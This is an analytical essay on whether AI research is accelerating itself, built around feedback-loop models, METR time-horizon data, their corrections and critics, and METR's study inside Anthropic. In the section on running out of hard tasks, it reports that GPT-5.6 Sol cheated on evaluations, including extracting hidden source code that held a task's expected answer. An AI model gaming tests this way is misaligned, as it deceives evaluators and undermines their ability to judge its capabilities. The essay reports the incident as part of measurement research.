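This reply is strongest if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might therefore keep finding better algorithms that need more compute than anyone has. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing, and that they could look for different ones if it stopped.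 This is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it so far, because the leading companies have never had to work for long without growing compute.

Better AI also earns money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model but expect it to be slower, since it runs through the wider economy. The loop is also easier to interrupt. They cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

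### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that the part of a job nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the job as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 26% of research work, which is Anthropic's figure, research can go at most 1.35 times as fast, even if the AI works instantly, because people still need 74% of the original time. Anthropic's true limit is higher because its AI also helps with much of the remaining work. If AI does 90% of the work, the limit rises to ten times the original speed.

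The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, a company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

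However abundant AI labour becomes, research effort in this model can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. If σ = 0, it can't, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's limit, so automating 90% of tasks allows at most a tenfold increase. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the economy, which raises that limit to about 370-fold. The value of σ therefore determines whether an AI company could get a huge speedup from partial automation or only a modest one.

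The limit also rises as AI takes on more tasks. To estimate how fast, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do all research tasks shorter than its time horizon and none longer, then fits a curve to the times METR recorded for people doing 96 tasks. On that curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. A company that had automated 90% of its research would reach 96% after one more doubling and over 98% after two. Longer horizons therefore speed up research, which in turn lengthens horizons further.

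For this loop to keep accelerating without more chips or people, two returns both have to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The growth rates in the table are continuous yearly rates, so 0.92 means a 2.5-fold increase per year.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| g_R, growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
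| g_h, growth in time horizons | 1.93, a doubling every 131 days | 1.57–2.36 |
| s, share of horizon growth due to better software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k, how quickly work thins out at longer task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ, ease of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The central values give efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations, only capability returns did in 37%, and only efficiency returns did in 7%.

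Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. The pace of efficiency gains also matters more than all the other inputs combined. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest gains, compared with 85% of draws in the fifth with the fastest.

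Even that 49% comes from a model that covers the compute for running AI researchers but not shortages of compute for experiments or training. The model also measures research effort by staff numbers alone. If effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, efficiency returns would be 0.84 instead of 1.07, and the central case would no longer produce an explosion.

The estimate of capability returns looks safer, but METR chose its tasks to test models, and they aren't a sample of how AI researchers spend their time. Real research probably includes more long projects, which would mean a lower k. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range for k, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero has about the same effect, and making both changes lowers returns to about 0.5. The calculation also assumes that horizons keep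 growing as they have. If Newman is right about how slowly models learn from long tasks, horizon growth would slow and capability returns would fall with it.

### Ideas run out, and so might data

Researchers can find each idea only once. They can't repeat the gains from removing duplicated text from training data or correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. But r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so diminishing returns are a strong objection only if they turn out worse than the estimates imply. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes one analysis that suggests they might be worse. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more research spending than before, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

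AI could also run out of the kind of idea it is good at finding. Automated researchers do best where answers are easy to check, for example when making existing code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI can't improve. A year of data might not be enough to distinguish a spurt from the start of a lasting acceleration.

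Patel is more optimistic. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him comparing AI research with mathematics, where he says models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects AI to find many neglected ideas in its own field through sheer persistence. The comparison is encouraging for ideas that need only thought, but testing an idea in AI research can require training a large model, which checking a proof does not.

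Data may also run short. Beren has argued that much of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better training data. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists reply that AI can generate its own training data. It can write many maths problems, keep the ones with verified answers, and train on those. It can also build simulated environments for other models to practise in. AI research is a convenient place to start because programs can test code automatically and AI companies already employ the human experts.

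That reply applies only to work that software can score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so it could speed up without AI getting much better at other work.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the process to sustain itself. By their definition, it would have to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or training compute. Their test multiplies three numbers:

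returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency growth > 1

This calculation assumes that the returns to research equal 1. Epoch AI's data imply that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The feedback loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic would have reached the threshold if the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

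The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's engineers later told the company that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. They therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

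That conclusion could easily change. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold drops to about 7%, which the loop already exceeds. An average over 16 points also would not show a recent increase in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 17%. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. By the same formula, those gains would make the loop three and a half to seven times too weak.

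The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar figure that month. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He gets there by treating self-improvement as a chain in which better AI produces more research and more research produces better AI, with diminishing returns at every step. Even full automation wouldn't remove those, so he doubts that it would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. (In a November post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he extends the argument to large numbers of agents working in parallel.)

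On a scale where a loop of strength 1 sustains itself, Naam's loop is 0.1 to 0.2 and Cunningham and colleagues' is about 0.6, so neither loop would sustain itself. By the same series as before, a loop of 0.6 would eventually make algorithms improve two and a half times as fast as they would without feedback, while Naam's would make them improve 11% to 25% faster. Both figures leave out the further help that AI researchers get from larger training runs. Most of the difference between the two estimates could come from how much of the engineers' reported fourfold gain is real.

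Naam's main evidence that the gain is small comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time, and their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Benchmarks suggested a horizon of about four hours for a model available in July, 16 times as long. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. An AI that needs a person to step in can still save that person hours, so a short horizon for unaided work doesn't rule out a large speedup. But OpenAI's July results were about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year, and that lack of a trend is harder to reconcile with a large speedup.

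### How long a generation takes

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI that does research got better the moment it discovered a better method. But a developer first has to train a new model, test it and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time this takes the generation time, and argues that recent models inspired by economics have neglected it. Including it makes growth that reaches infinity by a definite date harder to achieve than those models suggest. The paper also describes a type of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

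For example, suppose each generation takes at least two months, so at most six fit into a year. If the first generation doubles the time horizon once, the second doubles it twice, the third three times, and so on, the horizon doubles 21 times in six generations. The doubling time falls from two months to ten days, but the horizon is still finite at the end of the year.

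## What public measurements show about the pace

If AI were already speeding up its own development, or if long tasks needed few new skills, successive doublings of METR's time horizon should be getting closer together. The gaps between doublings did shrink around 2024, but it is much less clear whether they have kept shrinking since.

The table starts with GPT-4. Most of its values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its results on a larger set of tasks in January 2026. The value for o1 and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last row is secondhand, from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays The Information's account of METR's November update.

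| Model | Released or announced | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
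| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | not given |

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The estimate depends a lot on the fit's start date, and somewhat on which tasks METR uses.

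| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so both long-run figures use the same early values. Newer figures are similar. Poleg's site Old/New reports a doubling time of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on a METR results file that includes models up to April 2026. For November, Faisal gives about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is slower than the 89 days METR found in January, but it is based on different tasks and may cover a different period.

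The doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days cover overlapping periods, so they don't necessarily show a steady acceleration. If horizons had doubled every eight months until the end of 2023 and every three months in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time would be 5.4 months since 2019, 3.8 months since 2023 and 3 months since 2024, even though the pace changed only once.

### One bend or many

Comparing one model with the next avoids the overlap.

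| From | To | Months between releases | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-4 | 49 | 6.7 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 14 | 0.5 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

These rows don't look like continuous acceleration. Progress nearly stopped after GPT-4, then went very fast, then settled at a bit over three months per doubling. Individual rows are uncertain, though. If GPT-4o's true horizon was 10 minutes, the top of its interval, the doubling time in the second row drops to nine months and the third rises to 3.4 months. The change in pace is then smaller, and the pace after it is nearly constant.

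The first row is also less certain than it looks, because it uses a two-second horizon for GPT-2. One of METR's researchers points out that the long-run slope is much the same whether that horizon is half a second or three seconds (METR's note on the limits of the method), but the choice does affect how sharp the later bend looks. Horizons doubled every 5.6 months up to GPT-4 if GPT-2's horizon was half a second, and every eight months if it was three seconds.

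A single step up in pace fits the rows best, and an obvious candidate for its cause is the training behind o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning model". o1 was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. If the faster pace came from rapid growth in spending on this kind of training, it should end when that growth does. In early 2026, one forecaster who found this likely expected doublings to slow during the year and return to one every seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November, with little sign yet of that slowdown.

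The third possibility is that some of the bend comes from the tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models were the same, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Fithian's reanalysis gives another reason to suspect the tasks. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and the jump from GPT-4o to o1, from 5 minutes to 40, covers most of that range.

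Errors in estimating the length of long tasks could also exaggerate the pace, but probably not by enough to explain the whole bend. Horizons doubled six times in 18 months, from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the true pace was one doubling every seven months, METR must have overstated Opus 4.5's horizon about tenfold relative to GPT-4o's. But 80% of its researchers' estimates for individual tasks are within a factor of four of the true length, and the errors go in both directions.

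### The March 2026 correction

METR estimates each model's success curve by finding the horizon and slope that make its results most likely. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. A very capable model fails few of the suite's longest tasks, so its results there do little to constrain the curve, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14 and a half hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. The January values in the table predate the fix.

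A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the recent pace. While looking for other mistakes, METR's staff found a more important problem. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and those failures make the fitted curve much shallower. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

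Task times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task times, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by about a third. METR is very unsure of the size of this adjustment.

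The measured horizon also depends on which tasks are included. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at that type of work.

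Here is what these choices do to the apparent pace between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, keeping GPT-5 at its January value of 214 minutes.

| How METR estimates Opus 4.6's horizon | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3.4 |
| All tasks, adjusted for noisy times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 5.5 |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 5.9 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy times | 5 hours 20 minutes | 10 |

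The longer figures are somewhat too long, because the March correction probably lowered GPT-5's horizon as well. Even so, someone could use METR's own data and defensible methods to argue that progress was slowing in early 2026. Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the newest models' 50% horizons, so the recent pace is more likely overstated than understated.

### Why the curves can't be told apart

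In its original paper, METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, using models released up to March 2025. The exponential fit much better than the straight line or the hyperbola, which is an extreme case of superexponential growth because it reaches infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because horizons have shown no sign of levelling off and the first half of an S looks like an exponential. In a June 2026 study of horizons when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning, an exponential explained slightly more of the variation than a hyperbola, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.82.

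These tests are evidence against the most extreme curve, but Kokotajlo's guess that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is much milder. One reanalysis fitted four curves to METR's data: an exponential, two kinds of superexponential and one that levels off. It also allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. All four curves fit about equally well, even with the models from 2019 onwards added, but their forecasts differed greatly.

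There are about eight doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Suppose one curve over that period has equal doubling times, and another has each doubling take 10% less time than the last. If both curves start and end at the same points, they are never more than about 0.8 of a doubling apart, or a factor of 1.8. That gap is within METR's usual error bars, so the two curves are hard to tell apart.

If both curves are extended at the average pace since GPT-4, the exponential completes six more doublings in roughly two years, rising from 12 hours to about 770 hours, or between four and five months of work. By then, the other curve has gone to infinity. No statistical method can use the past eight doublings to choose confidently between these two futures without much more precise measurements or some other reason to prefer one.

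Testing more models would help less than one might hope, because many have similar capabilities and a flaw in the shared test tasks affects all of them. The useful evidence would come from later doublings, where the curves separate, but METR's measurements have been getting worse in that range.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only with a mix of tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. People had completed just 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

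Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. Longer tasks would fix this, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one timed attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR would also have to find skilled programmers who can take weeks off from their jobs, and some of them would fail the task, leaving METR without a usable time.

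By June, a new model's measured time horizon could depend on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different time horizons from the same runs.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Months per doubling since Opus 4.6 |
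|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | no progress |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.8 |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given | about 1 or less |

Depending on which row is used, AI progress had stalled, doubled its pace or tripled it. METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a value checked against the trend can't also be evidence of whether the trend has changed.

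METR's November update added longer tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours and is comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about every four months from February to September, no faster than in 2025. But the human completion times for the added tasks are estimates, and the update's title (Kinniment et al.) says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The Mythos jump

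The best candidate for a second bend is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic measured the speed-up by fitting a trend line with one bend and trying different places for the bend. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. The second ratio is much larger because the period after that bend contains almost nothing but the jump itself.

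The same article converted the larger speed-up into horizon doublings and predicted that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of 87 hours. Todd expected about 40 hours, based on how Anthropic's index and METR's horizons had moved together before. The trend of one doubling every three months implied about 19 hours. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours rules out the first prediction but is compatible with the other two figures, so it doesn't show whether there was a jump.

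Todd considers four explanations. Mythos Preview might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it can't repeat. The model might have picked up general skills for long tasks, as Kokotajlo and Lifland would predict, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds the first two most plausible. Anthropic said it was confident that the gains it had identified came from human research, without significant help from AI.

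Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend. That fits a one-off increase in size better than a lasting change of pace, although nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept improving at the same rate. Zvi never found this argument convincing and thinks unreleased models have since made it untenable. Public measurements leave those models out, so if companies are keeping their best systems private for longer, the measurements will show an acceleration late or understate it.

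### Other yardsticks

Horizons at 80% success show less sign of a speedup than those at 50%. In Todd's account, Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% but on it, or slightly below, at 80%. Its 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This could mean models were getting better at occasionally completing long tasks without becoming reliable at them.

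The divergence between the 50% and 80% horizons is weak evidence that reliability is falling behind, because it could also come from shallow fitted curves, which push the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. When METR gave every model the same slope, the fitted curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than its standard method did. With a common slope, the two horizons have the same doubling time by construction.

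The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). On the institute's own cybersecurity tasks, the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. Mythos Preview was best known for hacking, so this might be a real acceleration largely confined to one field.

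The public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is a better check on whether the 2024 bend came from METR's choice of tasks, because it combines 37 benchmarks and doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. So the bend isn't only an artefact of METR's tasks. April is several months before o1, which slightly weakens the case that reasoning models caused the bend, but the date is imprecise because there are so few models around it.

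Since then, the index has risen fairly steadily. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, which is about 16 points a year. As with METR's series, the apparent change in pace depends on which model the comparison starts from. The best score rose by only about 12 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, which could be read as evidence of acceleration since then. Mythos Preview doesn't stand out on this index either, though outsiders had to estimate its score by converting Anthropic's.

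Comparing the two series gives a rough test of the argument that longer tasks need fewer new skills. If each doubling is easier than the last, models should need fewer index points per doubling as horizons grow.

| From | To | Index points gained | Horizon doublings | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | o1 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | 17 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

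The number falls and then rises again, so it shows no sign so far that doublings are getting easier. The last row matters most for the argument but is also the least reliable, because it combines an approximate horizon from the new tasks with one from the old tasks. If Astra's true horizon were twice as long, the figure would be 3.8. Lifland doesn't expect the effect to be substantial until tasks take weeks or months, so he could reasonably say that this test comes too early.

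METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, starting from very different levels. These findings somewhat support the long-run trend, but they are weak evidence about its shape because researchers have measured these fields less thoroughly than software.

### The critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of current AI, objects to METR's use of human completion times to measure how hard tasks are for AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he bases part of his discussion on a payment-processing task that took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. He accepts that METR built its tasks with great care, but thinks it makes little sense to turn such times into a scale for AI. METR agrees that human time is a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for a model. In the reanalysis that tried four curves, a task one standard deviation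 harder than average for its length was as hard for models as an average task almost five times as long.

Noise like this would barely change the estimate of the long-run doubling time, even if errors grow with task length, because METR's tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths. It could still noticeably change the estimate for a single year, because a year covers only a few doublings.

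Marcus wrote again in May 2026, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR's result for Mythos Preview alarmed people on social media. He calls 50% success a low bar and says the chart covers only software. He adds that much of the recent improvement may come from tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. He compares people who extend the curve indefinitely to parents who see a baby double its weight in four months and expect the doubling to continue until college.

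The first two points are about what a horizon means and don't bear much on how fast it is growing. Marcus himself says the 80% chart has the same general shape. The point about tools does bear on the pace, because if adding tools produced part of the recent gains, those gains might end once models have all the useful ones. METR's data can't settle this, because METR tests each model together with its tools. The comparison with babies is a good reminder that exponential growth ends, but it doesn't show whether horizons will stop growing at 40 hours or at 40 years.

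In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes how METR collected its data. He points out that METR recruited testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and had only about three successful attempts per task. METR also paid testers by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Of the 35 task families he could check, 11 had public solutions that models might have seen in training.

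The sample is small, but the objection to hourly pay is weaker than it sounds because METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. If a task took people four hours on average and the base rate was $60 an hour, then under the rules Witkin describes, the fastest tester, finishing in three hours, would get $540, and one who took five hours would get $420. Even if testers did work slowly, this would distort the measured pace only if it lengthened long tasks proportionally more than short ones.

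METR's later comparison resolves much of the worry that models had memorised public solutions. If they had, leaving out the public tasks should have substantially lowered most models' horizons, but it did so only for Opus 4.6. This is more reassuring about the trend up to the end of 2025 than about the first months of 2026.

Witkin's best point is about how realistic the tasks are. METR's "messiness" score counts features of real work, such as scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this result should have been the headline. He's right that it's closer to what an employer would want to know, but models improved at a fairly similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

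METR has started to test the kind of work that Marcus and Witkin say is missing. For the November update, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's own researchers scored the results. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Because no model produced a useful evaluation, METR can't calculate a doubling time yet, and it will take at least a few more generations of models to find out how quickly AI is improving at that kind of judgement.

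## What records from inside the AI companies show

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, where they could study unreleased models that public measurements leave out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 staff interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse the data.

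Besides benchmark scores, METR saw records of gains in algorithmic efficiency, the compute used in many kinds of training, staff numbers, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents, among other material in its list, which Zvi reproduces. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

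### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on AECI, the company's internal capability index, 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of method. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The project team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, but most concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader work.

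When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's own models are the better guide to its pace.

The estimate also depends on three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. The estimate would be expected to rise if progress were still accelerating. But three strong models could also raise it without any lasting change in pace, because the last few points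 on a chart strongly affect the slope of a fitted line.

Part of the gain may be a one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart with a jump at that model and a new slope afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if it began ten weeks later to give researchers time to start using the model. This was one person's quick exercise with an AI assistant, but it suggests that a jump explains some of the acceleration and leaves much of it unexplained. METR also rejects the idea that there was only a jump.

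### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures, but readers can't see them, so they can't check this claim themselves.

If METR is right, the other sources of progress must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. The table shows how fast algorithms would have to improve to produce each speed-up, under three assumptions: index points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, Anthropic's training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and better algorithms used to multiply effective compute by 3.5 a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated for the field.

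| Speed-up in the index | Yearly gain from better algorithms |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5-fold |
| 1.4 times | 10-fold |
| 1.9 times | 38-fold |

"Algorithms" here means everything apart from training compute, including better training data. A 38-fold gain in one year would be extraordinary, which is a reason to take the lower estimates seriously and helps explain why the result surprised METR's team. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

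METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Most of that help comes from AI assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

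Staff surveys report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

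Code output is a bit more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated what this implied for researchers' total output under several standard economic models. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled output, though Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, but AI can easily write three lines where a person would have written one.

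If researchers became twice as productive, research effort would rise by a factor of only about 1.6, based on the weights Whitfill and colleagues used for staff and compute. Researchers would have to become 2.8 times as productive to double research effort.

Anthropic was also hiring. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention this, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. These are a few opinions among many, but they show that people with access to the data disagree about the cause.

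METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI causes most of it now. If the pace doubled in October 2025 and then stayed constant, those other causes must have faded just as AI's contribution grew. It seems more likely that the pace kept rising during the year and that fitting a single straight line hides this. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. A single increase would shorten doubling times but leave them constant afterwards, whereas repeated increases would make growth superexponential.

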